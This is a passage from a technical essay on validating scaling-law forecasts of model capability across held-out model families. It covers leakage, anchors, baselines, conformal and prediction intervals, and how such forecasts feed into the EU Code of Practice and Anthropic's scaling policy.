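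Successors cause a similar problem, since a later family is often built with its predecessor's data and methods. Maia Polo and colleagues do not test on an older family if the fit includes a newer version, so they never use Llama 3 to predict Llama 2. They could instead have removed Llama 3 from the fit for that fold and tested on Llama 2, which would have given them another test family.

Predecessors of the test family can stay in the fitting data, because they would be available in a real forecast. When Llama 3 is the test family, for example, the fit can include Llama 2. The resulting error then applies to developers with earlier public models and is less informative about developers without them.

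A forecaster who holds out a model family also has to remove models trained on that family's outputs from the fitting data, even if another company built them. Developers may not disclose such training, so the forecaster can run the validation twice, first removing only the documented cases and then also removing the suspected ones. If the error is much higher in the second run, the first result probably depended on the suspected models.

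### Leaks in the preparation of the data

Information can also leak through calculations that come before the fit. Capability scores are a common case. If the principal component analysis behind them includes the removed family, that family's scores help to decide which combinations of benchmarks count as capability. The correct order is to compute the average score on each benchmark and the component weights without the removed family, and then apply them to it:

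S_new = w · Γ(X_new − μ)

Here X_new holds the new model's benchmark scores, μ the other models' averages, Γ the component weights, and w the weights that combine the components into one score. The number of components or skills is also part of the fit. Cai and colleagues compared versions with one to twelve skills on their combined data and chose four. In a leave-one-family-out test, they would have to repeat that comparison in every fold.

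Using a result is a leak if the forecaster won't have it in the real case. The target model's scores on cheap benchmarks are a legitimate input if the model already exists and anyone can run those benchmarks on it, but not if nobody has trained it yet.

A chess experiment shows how much these choices matter. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning to improve them at chess puzzles. Their relation first predicts a model's pre-training loss from its size and data, then uses that loss to predict the share of puzzles it will solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The team validated it on 36 training runs in several ways:

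| What the team held out | What the prediction still used | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The run's measured pre-training loss | 1.0 |
| One run | A loss formula fitted on all runs | 1.9 |
| All runs of one model size | Nothing from that size | 2.4 |

The errors are root-mean-square, so large misses get extra weight. The middle row contains a leak because the loss formula was fitted partly on the held-out run. The last row removes that leak but also makes the task harder, so the difference between 1.9 and 2.4 doesn't isolate the leak's effect. All three figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

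### Anchors have to be reported

Using an anchor measurement from the target family is not a leak if the real forecaster will have one too, but it changes what the error means. In the invented example, a single accurate anchor from Q would reduce Q's error from 29 points to zero, because the four families have the same steepness. The anchored and unanchored errors would both be leave-one-family-out errors, but only the unanchored one applies to a family that nobody has tested.

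Sloth's main test is anchored on each family's smallest model. Maia Polo and colleagues state this clearly, but anyone who quotes only the average error could easily mistake it for the error on a completely unseen family. A paper should state the number of anchors, the size of each, and how far the predicted models lie beyond them. It should also report the error without any anchor, since the difference shows how much the forecaster gains from measuring the target.

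### Holding out the largest and latest models

Holding out a family tests whether the relation transfers to another family, but not whether it holds at a larger scale. Most real forecasts need both. To test both, the forecaster fits the relation without the test family or any model above a compute threshold, then predicts the test family's models above that threshold. If the real target has 30 times as much compute as the largest model in the data, the models being predicted should have about 30 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit.

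It helps to compare the errors for known and new families, both within and beyond the fitted range of scale. If the formula predicts new families well within that range but known families poorly beyond it, an anchor won't solve the problem, and the forecaster needs larger source models or a better formula.

Small models may not show which formula is better. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a formula for vision-language models, with and without a term that lowers the predicted benefit of extra training data for strong models. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the average errors were almost the same, at 1.26 and 1.27 points. For a base model with 72 billion parameters, the average errors were 2.06 points with the term and 2.37 without it. A developer who learns from the large model that the term helps can include it in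 the next formula, but then needs another large model for a clean test.

To test forecasts about future models, the forecaster fits on all models released before a cutoff date and predicts results for later ones. Unlike ordinary folds, this split works in only one direction, because a forecast made in 2024 can't use models from 2026. The strongest test is to publish the fitted formula before the new models appear, as Ruan and colleagues did in 2024.

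### Baselines

An error of 4 points is impressive if scores range from 30% to 90%, but not if every model scores within 4 points of the average. A result therefore has to beat simple forecasts that use the same information. Without an anchor, these are the average score of the source models and a single compute curve for all families. With an anchor, the forecaster should add two more: repeating the anchor's score unchanged, and drawing a curve with the shared slope through the anchor. The improvement over a baseline is

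1 − e/e_baseline

where e is the method's error. A value of zero means that the method adds nothing, and a negative value means that it does worse than the baseline.

Comparing an anchored method with an unanchored baseline exaggerates the method's benefit. The Sloth results avoid this by including an anchored compute curve as a baseline.

The comparison should also include benchmarks where the smallest models score near zero without hints, because an ordinary sigmoid extrapolates very poorly from those scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves on the smallest models of a family, adding part of the correct solution to the prompt so that they score above zero, and then uses the fitted curves to predict scores without hints. For each family and benchmark, it reports whether the average forecast beats a baseline on the largest model.

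### Each family's error

The chess experiment also shows why an average is not enough. When Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn, the errors were 1.3 points for 20 million parameters, 1.6 for 50 million, 1.7 for 200 million and 4.8 for 680 million. The average of 2.4 is half the error for the 680-million fold, the only one that extrapolates upwards. Shen and colleagues therefore use 4.8 as their best estimate of the error at the top of the range, and warn that errors beyond that range will be at least as large.

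A table of folds should give each family's average signed error as well as its absolute error. Errors of +5 and −5 on two models suggest noise, while +5 on both suggests that the family is less efficient than the others and that an anchor would help. The table should also give the range of model sizes in each fold, any anchors, and the baseline's error on the same models.

The refitted parameters are also worth checking. Li and colleagues estimated how much each of 40 text benchmarks contributes to predicting a vision-language model's performance. They refitted the relation six times, four of them with one family left out. The sign of the contribution was unstable for nine benchmarks. A test of logical expressions had the most negative contribution in the full fit, but its average over the six refits was slightly positive. The predictions may still be accurate, but a developer would be wrong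 to conclude from the full fit that skill at this test makes a model a worse starting point for a vision-language model.

### What published tests held out

Three studies from 2026 used different parts of this procedure. Li and colleagues built vision-language models on top of language models and left out families of those language models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark accuracy and tested it on two model families that were not in its training data. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, left out mixture-of-experts models by size and by sparsity, the share of a model's experts that are active for each token.

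| Study and test | Held out | Scale compared with the fitted models | Target results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, by family | Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3, Gemma-2 | Mostly within the range; some Qwen3 models outside it | Text benchmark scores |
| Li and colleagues, large model | Qwen2.5-72B, base and tuned | Far beyond the range | Text benchmark scores |
| Hu and colleagues, new families | Pythia (70 million and 1.4 to 12 billion), OLMo-Hybrid-7B | All outside the range of 90 million to 1 billion | First 20% of each training run |
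| Tian and colleagues, by group | One sparsity level or one active size | Within the range, except for the end groups | None |
| Tian and colleagues, frozen target | A 12-billion-parameter model with 1/64 of its experts active | Beyond the range in sparsity, tokens, compute and total size, but not in active size | None |

### New language models inside a vision-language model

Li and colleagues trained more than 150 vision-language models, starting from 34 language models in seven families and using one training recipe. Their formula is

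P = A·S + (B₀ − B₁·S)·ln D + P₀

where P is average accuracy on 35 benchmarks that combine images and text, S is the language model's capability score, and D is the amount of multimodal training data. The other symbols are fitted constants. The forecast needs no results from the new vision-language model, but it does need a finished language model to measure S.

The team held out four families in turn, including both base and tuned versions. They did not hold out Llama-3.2 or Mistral. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely except at a few checkpoints, where they deviated noticeably. The paper shows these results only as plots, without an error for each family, so a reader can't tell which family was hardest to predict or how much the method improved on a baseline for that family.

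For the 72-billion-parameter models, the errors at the start of the measured training curve were 1.9 points for the base version and 0.7 for the tuned one. The extrapolation is substantial, since both models had capability scores above 0.6, while those with up to 8 billion parameters scored no more than 0.34. But ten of the 32 language models in the fit were from Qwen3, the same developer's next generation, so the test is stronger evidence for extrapolation in scale than for transfer to a new developer. The team also trained every vision-language model itself, so neither test covers a change in the multimodal recipe.

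### A neural network as the scaling relation

Hu and colleagues trained their forecaster on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. It predicts a model's accuracy later in a run from the model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model assigns to individual words in a fixed text. Across 66 tasks and several kinds of test, the forecaster's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional sigmoid that converts loss to accuracy.

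These averages include easier tests, such as new random seeds and a new dataset at familiar model sizes, so they don't estimate the error on a new family. On Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, the sigmoid's error was about four times its error on new seeds. The neural forecaster still did better than every alternative on these two families, even though OLMo-Hybrid contains recurrent layers and all the training runs used transformers. Family and scale changed together in this test, so it can't show which change raised the sigmoid's error.

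The methods also received different information. The sigmoid received the held-out model's actual future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but it was not adjusted to any of that model's accuracies. The neural forecaster received no future loss, but it did receive anchors, the accuracies from the first 20% of the run. A version of the neural forecaster that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid. Hu and colleagues credit this to the combination of the flexible network and the accuracy history. Shifting the sigmoid to match the same early accuracies would show how much of the gain comes from the anchors alone.

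The gain varies greatly between tasks. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the neural forecaster's error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for a baseline that always predicts the task's average accuracy in the training data. On BoolQ, a reading test, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0. For predicting a single capability, the results on similar tasks are therefore a better guide than the average over all 66.

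### Unseen sparsity levels and a frozen target

Tian and colleagues predicted the best training settings rather than loss or accuracy. They used 1,800 training runs to find the best learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, and the best batch size, the number of tokens per update. They modeled the best learning rate as a power law in compute and sparsity, and the best batch size as a power law in training tokens and sparsity.

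One study left out each of four sparsity levels in turn, and then each of six active sizes. In every fold, it identified the best settings again and refitted all the coefficients using only the remaining runs. It took the median error within each group and then averaged over groups, so that groups with more results didn't dominate. For unseen sparsity levels, the predicted learning rate was typically off by a factor of 1.11 and the predicted batch size by 1.17. A formula that ignored sparsity gave factors of 1.28 and 1.21, so including sparsity improved the learning rate predictions much more than the batch size predictions.

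The team then froze its predictions for a model with 12 billion parameters, twice the largest total size in the fit, before looking at the model's losses. It did the same with predictions from formulas that two other research groups had published. With their original coefficients, those formulas led to losses 0.72% and 0.90% higher than the team's own. After the team refitted them on its data, the gaps shrank to 0.14% and 0.10%, so most of the disadvantage came from borrowing coefficients fitted on other recipes, not from the form of the equations. The remaining gaps could be noise, because the team tested only one target and did not repeat the runs with other random seeds. All the models also shared one basic design, data mixture and optimiser, so the target tested a new sparsity and scale, not a new family.

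## What the held-out error does and does not establish

Suppose leave-one-family-out validation on 20 families gives an average error of 4 points. We can expect a forecast for a new family to miss by about 4 points only if that family resembles the 20, and even then the average doesn't show how large a single miss could be.

### What the average is an average of

Leave-one-family-out validation is a form of cross-validation, which means fitting on part of a dataset, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguish two errors that it might estimate. Err_XY is the expected error of the formula fitted to the data at hand, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Err is the average of Err_XY over all datasets of the same size that could have come from the same population, so it describes the fitting method rather than any one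 fitted formula.

Bates and colleagues prove that, for a linear formula fitted by least squares to data with normal noise, cross-validation estimates Err (the average error over possible training sets) better than Err_XY (the error of the particular fit). The fit's future error depends on its coefficients, while the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. In this setting, coefficients and residuals are independent once the inputs, such as N and D, are fixed. An unusually low held-out error is therefore no reason to think that this particular fit is unusually good. Joint fits of benchmark scores are more complicated, but many are close to linear in log-odds, so the same caution is reasonable for them.

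The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Model families are not a random sample from any population, so the forecaster has to assume a link between the old families and the new one.

### When a new family counts as another draw

That assumption is that the families are exchangeable, which means the results of the k source families and the target have the same joint probability distribution whatever order they are listed in. Informally, nothing known beforehand about the target makes a large error more likely for it than for any of the source families.

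*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends the idea to grouped data, such as pupils in classrooms. Its condition, hierarchical exchangeability, requires both the groups and the observations within each group to be interchangeable. Model families usually fail the second requirement, because the model of interest is typically the family's largest and not a random member. A forecaster can get around this by reducing each family to one number, such as the error on its largest model when the fit includes only models a tenth of that size. The forecast for the target must then extrapolate by the same factor.

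Exchangeable families don't have to be independent. Exchangeability can still hold when shared web text pushes all their scores in one direction, as long as it affects the target family to the same degree. It fails if the target comes from a developer with very different data, or if someone chose the target because it looked unusual.

A model can pass validation and still fail to transfer, as a medical example shows. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) used real patient records to simulate the development of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model was developed on data from 2,263 patients in 10 specialist centres, and its predicted risks were accurate at another specialist centre. In general hospitals, it predicted 3,126 cancers when there were 1,629. The share of malignant tumours was 43% in the specialist data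 and 17% in the general hospitals, so holding out specialist centres one at a time could not have revealed the problem. Re-estimating the model's intercept on general-hospital patients might correct the overestimate, much as an anchor measurement sets the level for a new model family.

Validation is better at refuting a claim of transfer than at supporting one. One well-measured error of 29 points, like the one for the invented family Q, disproves the claim that a relation predicts every family to within 10 points. Small errors on twenty families don't rule out a large error on the twenty-first, and they make one unlikely only if that family is exchangeable with the rest.

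Past results can also be evidence against exchangeability. If the five newest of 20 families had the five largest errors, the forecaster should doubt that the next family will be like the average one, because exchangeable families would produce that pattern with a probability of only 1 in 15,504. The absence of such a trend is weaker evidence for exchangeability, since the next family may still differ from the earlier ones.

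### The chance that the next family is the worst so far

Let e₁ to e_k be the errors on k families and e_(k+1) the error on the next one. If these k + 1 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, each is equally likely to be the largest. Therefore

P(e_(k+1) > all earlier errors) = 1/(k + 1)

If errors on different families are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the chance that the next family's error exceeds the worst of k held-out errors is 1/(k + 1), barring ties. Getting that chance down to 5% takes at least 19 held-out families. With only four, a forecaster who treats the worst held-out error as a limit has a 20% chance of seeing the next family exceed it, and the calculation gives no estimate of how far.

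Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns this ranking argument into prediction intervals. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, apply it to grouped data and separate two tasks: predicting an observation from a new group, which corresponds to forecasting a new family, and predicting another observation from a known group, which corresponds to forecasting another member of a family already measured. For a new group, an interval from the smallest to the largest past value needs at least 2/α − 1 groups, where α is the accepted chance of a miss, because the new value can fall outside at either end. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 39 groups.

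The exact 1/(k + 1) result also holds only if all the errors come from one fixed formula. Lee and colleagues therefore fit the formula on some groups and measure its errors on others, called calibration groups. With 30 families, a forecaster could fit the formula on 11 and calibrate on the other 19.

Leave-one-family-out validation uses every family both to fit the relation and to test it, so the exact result no longer applies. Dunn and colleagues mention a related leave-one-out method, the jackknife+, which guarantees coverage of 1 − 2α, though in practice its coverage is close to 1 − α. An interval built for 95% coverage is therefore guaranteed only 90%. Raising the guarantee to 95% requires 39 families instead of 19.

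### Why extra models don't make up for missing families

Lee and colleagues give each of the K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among the group's observations. They assign the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite error, which represents the unseen group. The 95% limit is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 0.95. With ten families as the calibration groups, the measured errors have a total weight of only 10/11, or about 91%, so the limit is infinite however many models each family has.

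The same is largely true of the average error. Suppose errors vary between families with standard deviation σ_b and between models of one family with standard deviation σ_w. With k independent families and m models in each, the standard error of the average is

√((σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/k)

If the standard deviation of the error is 4 points between families (σ_b) and 2 points within them (σ_w), testing three models from each of five families gives a mean error with a standard error of 1.86 points. Testing 30 models per family instead of three lowers the standard error only to 1.80, while testing 20 families instead of five halves it to 0.93. Adding related families helps less because they amount to fewer independent families.

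Measurements from the target family can reduce the number of source families needed. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a new group that already has a few results. They use half of those results to adjust the prediction and the rest for calibration. They also have to assign the new group a final size, so they copy the size of a randomly chosen source group and leave that group out of the calibration.

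By their formula, a finite 95% limit requires 14 calibration families, plus the one that supplied the size, if every source family has five models and the target has two results so far. The method assumes that observations within a family are interchangeable, but the anchor measurements come from smaller models than the one being forecast. It also assumes that the number of models in a family is unrelated to their behaviour, which may be false if developers who release many sizes also train them differently.

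### Four families without a failure

Many validations end in a verdict instead of a ranking. Li and colleagues held out four families and judged the errors on all four acceptable, without stating what error would have been unacceptable. Suppose a fixed tolerance had defined failure, and let p be the share of all such families on which the forecast would fail. The probability of four successes is (1 − p)⁴ if the families are independent draws. Setting this equal to 5% gives

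p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Success on four held-out families rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 53%. A method that fails on half of all families would still pass this test 6% of the time. If two of the four families were related closely enough to count as one, the bound would rise to 63%. With one failure among four independent families, it would be 75%.

| Families validated | Chance that the next error is the largest so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after no failures |
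|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

The two columns differ because the ranking result averages over all the sets of families a forecaster might have drawn, while the upper bound allows for the possibility that the families actually drawn were unusually easy. A forecaster who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of families will fail needs 59 successes in a row, not 19.

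### An interval for a sixth slope

With fewer than 19 families, a forecaster can still calculate a finite 95% interval by assuming a shape for the distribution. If the families' values are independent draws from one normal distribution, the interval for the next family is

mean ± t(k−1)·s·√(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k values, and t(k−1) is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root accounts for the new family's own variation, and 1/k accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated mean. The t value replaces 1.96 because s is an estimate. It is 2.78 for five families and 2.09 for 20.

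The exponents α for the five families in the safety-probe study (0.405, 0.335, 0.216, 0.174 and 0.104) have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the 95% interval for a sixth family runs from about −0.12 to 0.62. At the low end, doubling the model's size raises the probe's error by 9%, and at the high end it cuts the error by 35%. If a small model of the sixth family had a probe error of 0.15, the forecast for a model 16 times larger would be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.21. The interval includes zero, which would mean no improvement with size, although error fell with size in all five families.

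The average slope is much less uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.40. Confusing a confidence interval with a prediction interval is a familiar mistake in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with seven trials of an antidepressant. The average benefit over placebo was 3.6 points on a depression scale, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. The widest prediction interval for a new trial ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.9, so the drug might not work in the next setting even though it clearly worked on average.

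Several details of the slope calculation are open to dispute, and the interval changes with each:

| Version of the calculation | 95% interval for a sixth exponent |
|---|---|
| Five families, normal distribution | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| t with k − 2 degrees of freedom | −0.18 to 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 averaged into one family | −0.16 to 0.62 |
| Estimation error of 0.08 per slope removed | −0.05 to 0.54 |
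| Normal distribution for the logarithm of α | 0.04 to 1.14 |

Medical statisticians often use k − 2 degrees of freedom. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in the variance between studies, and Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. When each family contributes one value and the values are normally distributed, k − 1 is exact.

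The same developer built both Qwen generations, so one can average them and count them as one family. This hardly changes the average slope, but having one fewer family raises the critical t value from 2.78 to 3.18.

Part of the spread between the five slopes is probably estimation error. Wu and Wei report a standard error of 0.02 for Qwen2.5, but the other slopes come from fewer models. The 0.08 in the table is an illustration. Removing that much noise narrows the interval for the true slope, but it still includes zero.

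The normal distribution is the most doubtful assumption, and five values are too few to test it. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that such intervals depend on normality between studies, and it compares scales for performance measures, including the C-statistic (another name for AUROC), to see which best satisfy that assumption. Taking logarithms of the slopes rules out implausible negative values but produces implausibly steep ones, so it doesn't reduce the overall uncertainty much.

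More families would narrow the interval, but if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, it would still run from 0.01 to 0.49 even with an unlimited number of families. About two-thirds of the current width reflects apparent differences between families, and the rest comes from having only five of them.

Even when the formula is correct, a 95% interval has 95% coverage only on average. Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses and recorded how much of the true distribution each interval covered. With five studies that differed strongly, one method averaged close to 95% coverage, but in 60% of the simulations its interval covered more than 99%. A few intervals that covered only 20% to 60% brought the average down. This variation largely disappeared with 100 studies. A forecaster with one interval from five families can't tell whether it covers nearly all of the distribution or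 far too little.

### Folds that share their data

With 20 families, each fold holds out one and fits the relation on the other 19, so any two folds share 18 training families. The folds' errors are therefore not independent, even if the families are. The usual standard error of the average (the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number) does not account for this dependence.

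Bates and colleagues simulated the consequences using ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with 90 observations and 1,000 candidate inputs. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. The right correction for a set of model families could be larger or smaller. It can't be calculated from the folds of a single cross-validation because, as Bates and colleagues point out, earlier work proved that one run can't give an unbiased estimate of its own standard error.

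The four invented families from the previous section show how one family can affect every fold. Without Q in the dataset, the errors for P, R and V would have been 0, +5 and −4 points instead of −7, −1 and −11. Including Q lowers the other three forecasts by almost 7 points each. This one inefficient family could lead someone who looked only at the table of folds to conclude that the method underestimates most families.

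In this simple method, the signed errors in the curves' positions also have to cancel. If xᵢ is the position of family i and x̄ is the average of all k positions, the held-out error is

xᵢ − (average of the others) = (k/(k − 1))·(xᵢ − x̄)

These errors always add up to zero, so an average signed error of zero is not evidence that the relation is unbiased for a new family. The errors in each fold would be the same even if every source family were ten times as efficient as the target.

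Predicting each of the five probe slopes from the average of the other four gives a held-out root-mean-square error of 0.14. By the same formula, the 95% interval for a sixth family's slope extends 0.37 on either side, which is 2.7 times the held-out error. Quoting the held-out error as a margin of safety would therefore greatly understate how far a prediction could miss.

### Choosing the formula with the lowest error

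A validation used to pick the best of several formulas understates the winner's error, because the winner's lead is partly luck. Suppose ten formulas all have a true average error of 4 points, and the validation measures each one with an independent standard error of 0.5. The lowest measured error will average about 3.2. In practice, all ten formulas are tested on the same families, so a hard family raises all their errors together. If the measurements have a correlation of 0.8, the expected lowest error rises to about 3.7.

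The choice of formula may still be sound. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either one, because the difficulties they share largely cancel. A forecaster can therefore trust the ranking of two formulas more than the error reported for the better one.

Nested validation corrects for the formulas that one forecaster tried, but not for what the whole field has learned from the same families. Cai and colleagues, for example, reused both data and terms from Sloth. Holding out Llama 3 from the final fit doesn't undo any influence that Llama 3's published results had on which formulas researchers kept. Only families released after the formula was final are free of this problem.

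### A new family at a new scale

Even if a relation passes separate tests on new families and at new scales, the two changes can interact. One can write the error for family f at scale c as

e(f, c) = u_f + v(c) + w_f(c)

Let u_f be family f's usual deviation from the common curve, v(c) the common curve's error at scale c, and w_f(c) any further deviation of family f at that scale. Holding out families within the fitted range of scales tests u_f. Holding out the largest models of several known families tests v(c) and shows how w_f(c) varies among those families. Only models from new families above the fitted range test all three together.

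Differences in slope are the obvious source of w_f(c), because the error from a borrowed slope grows with the distance from the anchor. The probe slopes have a standard deviation of 0.12, so a typical miss is about 18% for a model four times larger than the anchor and 74% for one 100 times larger. Validating only on families that span a factor of four would show the 18% error but not the 74% error.

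Extrapolation in scale alone can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a loss formula for particle-physics models on runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. It then predicted the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. All the models used the same recipe, so the result doesn't show that the formula would work as well for another family.

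The end of the size range that is harder to predict also differs between studies. In the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues, the largest size was the hardest to predict. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which studies language models that can look up documents, found the opposite. Leaving out the smallest of its six sizes gave an average error of 33.4%, while leaving out the largest gave 5.3%, the lowest of all. A forecaster therefore can't apply one study's extrapolation error to another.

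Shen and colleagues also made predictions for models with 32 million and 410 million parameters, which they had left out of the fit, and the errors were low. Both sizes lie between the smallest and largest fitted models, so the low errors give little support to the team's predictions for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

### Forecasts frozen before the results exist

Defenders of leave-one-family-out validation can accept all these limits and still argue that imperfect validation is better than none. Medical statisticians largely agree. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends leaving out one hospital, region or study at a time because this is more efficient and informative than splitting the data once. The practice is still rare in parts of medicine. Of the 50 heart-disease prediction studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, 39 ignored the grouping of patients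 by centre, and only one validated its model by leaving out one group at a time.

Without held-out validation, a forecaster would have only the residuals of the fit, which are smaller than the held-out errors because the curve was fitted to the same families it is compared with. When the prediction is a simple average of four families, each residual is 25% smaller than the corresponding held-out error. For flexible formulas, the gap can be much larger. Validation also identifies the families that a formula predicts badly, which may suggest what the formula lacks. However, the error on the next family can still exceed the average held-out error.

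A forecast fixed before a model family is released is a stronger test than validation on older families. The forecaster publishes the formula, its coefficients, the inputs and a tolerance, and someone else later measures the result. Nobody can adjust the formula to fit the outcome or accidentally include a related model's results in the fit. The forecast also tests whether the formula holds despite changes in the field since it was published, which validation on older families can't do.

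Existing examples test only some of what a forecaster needs, because none of them used scale alone to predict an unmeasured family beyond the fitted range. Wu and Wei recorded their predictions before they probed each larger model, but those models belonged to families they had already measured. Ruan and colleagues' preregistered test used the new models' own benchmark scores, and Tian and colleagues' frozen prediction was about training settings.

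One frozen forecast is only one result, so even if it succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, by the same calculation that gave 53% for four families. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* warns that a single outside test can mislead because the result depends heavily on which data the researchers choose. It describes leaving out one group at a time as a more reliable way to judge how a model will perform in general. Validation on past families therefore complements frozen forecasts by providing more tests, although they are less clean.

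Frozen forecasts can also mislead if forecasters publish only their successes or choose easy targets. A public register could prevent this by listing in advance which releases count, for example every new family above a stated amount of compute, and recording every miss. But if four families a year qualified, the register would take almost five years to reach 19 families, and by then developers might have changed their recipes so much that the earliest results were no longer exchangeable with the next one.

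## Using a transferred forecast in a safety decision

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on how it is used. A developer that tests early because a forecast was too high wastes some staff time, but one that skips a test because a forecast was too low may release a dangerous capability without safeguards. Under European rules and the leading developers' own policies, forecasts, compute figures and evidence from other models already play a part in such decisions.

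### What the EU Code takes from forecasts and other models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to fulfil those duties.

The compute threshold works like a scaling relation that uses the same curve for every family. In the invented example, family P scores 91% at 10²⁴ FLOPs and family Q needs 10²⁵ to match it, so a model from P could be as capable as one from Q and still fall well below the threshold. The chairs who led the drafting warned of a different problem in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. They had written the rules for 5 to 15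 developers, but the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested updating it or adding thresholds based on capability.

Under the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer has to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The developer can also use training compute to decide when to run extra, lighter tests during development. If a forecast makes it reasonably foreseeable that a risk will soon be unacceptable, the developer has to act before going ahead.

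The developer must also add a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must reflect several kinds of uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". When the assessment relies on a forecast, held-out errors are a natural measure of that accuracy.

If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, the Code doesn't require the developer to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or to give them free access afterwards. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this knowledge for the developer's own models and for models whose parameters and other necessary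 details the developer can access, which in practice excludes a competitor's closed model.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of the capability behind the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
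- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The developer has to run these benchmarks on the new model, so a predicted score is not enough. But the conditions don't require the two models to belong to the same family, so a lower score may only reflect an unfamiliar answer format. The last condition guards against this only if the developer knows that the models differ in how familiar they are with the format.

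Lightweight benchmarks are also imprecise. If two models each answer 1,000 questions, score about 62.5% and make independent errors, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 19,000 questions. König and colleagues cite evidence that estimates of a full benchmark score from a small subset of its questions fail for the most capable models.

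Under another exemption, the Code's security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. To know that the exemption applies, the developer needs a fair comparison between its own model family and another developer's.

### What the companies' frameworks take from them

Anthropic's early policy contained an explicit extrapolation, a buffer of 6× in scale between a tested model and a dangerous capability. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about the buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied instead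 on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might later need quantitative predictions.

Such a buffer is hard to use because the developer needs to know the steepness of the sigmoid to convert a factor of 6 in compute into points on a test. From a score of 62.5%, six times as much compute adds 20 points if the steepness is 1.5, 24 if it is 2, and 28 if it is 2.5. Using the steepness from another family could therefore make the buffer several points too small.

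The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of post-training improvements. Under the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It may analyse similar models together "with appropriate justification". The policy sets no numerical threshold for when a model is significantly more capable or when models are similar enough to analyse together.

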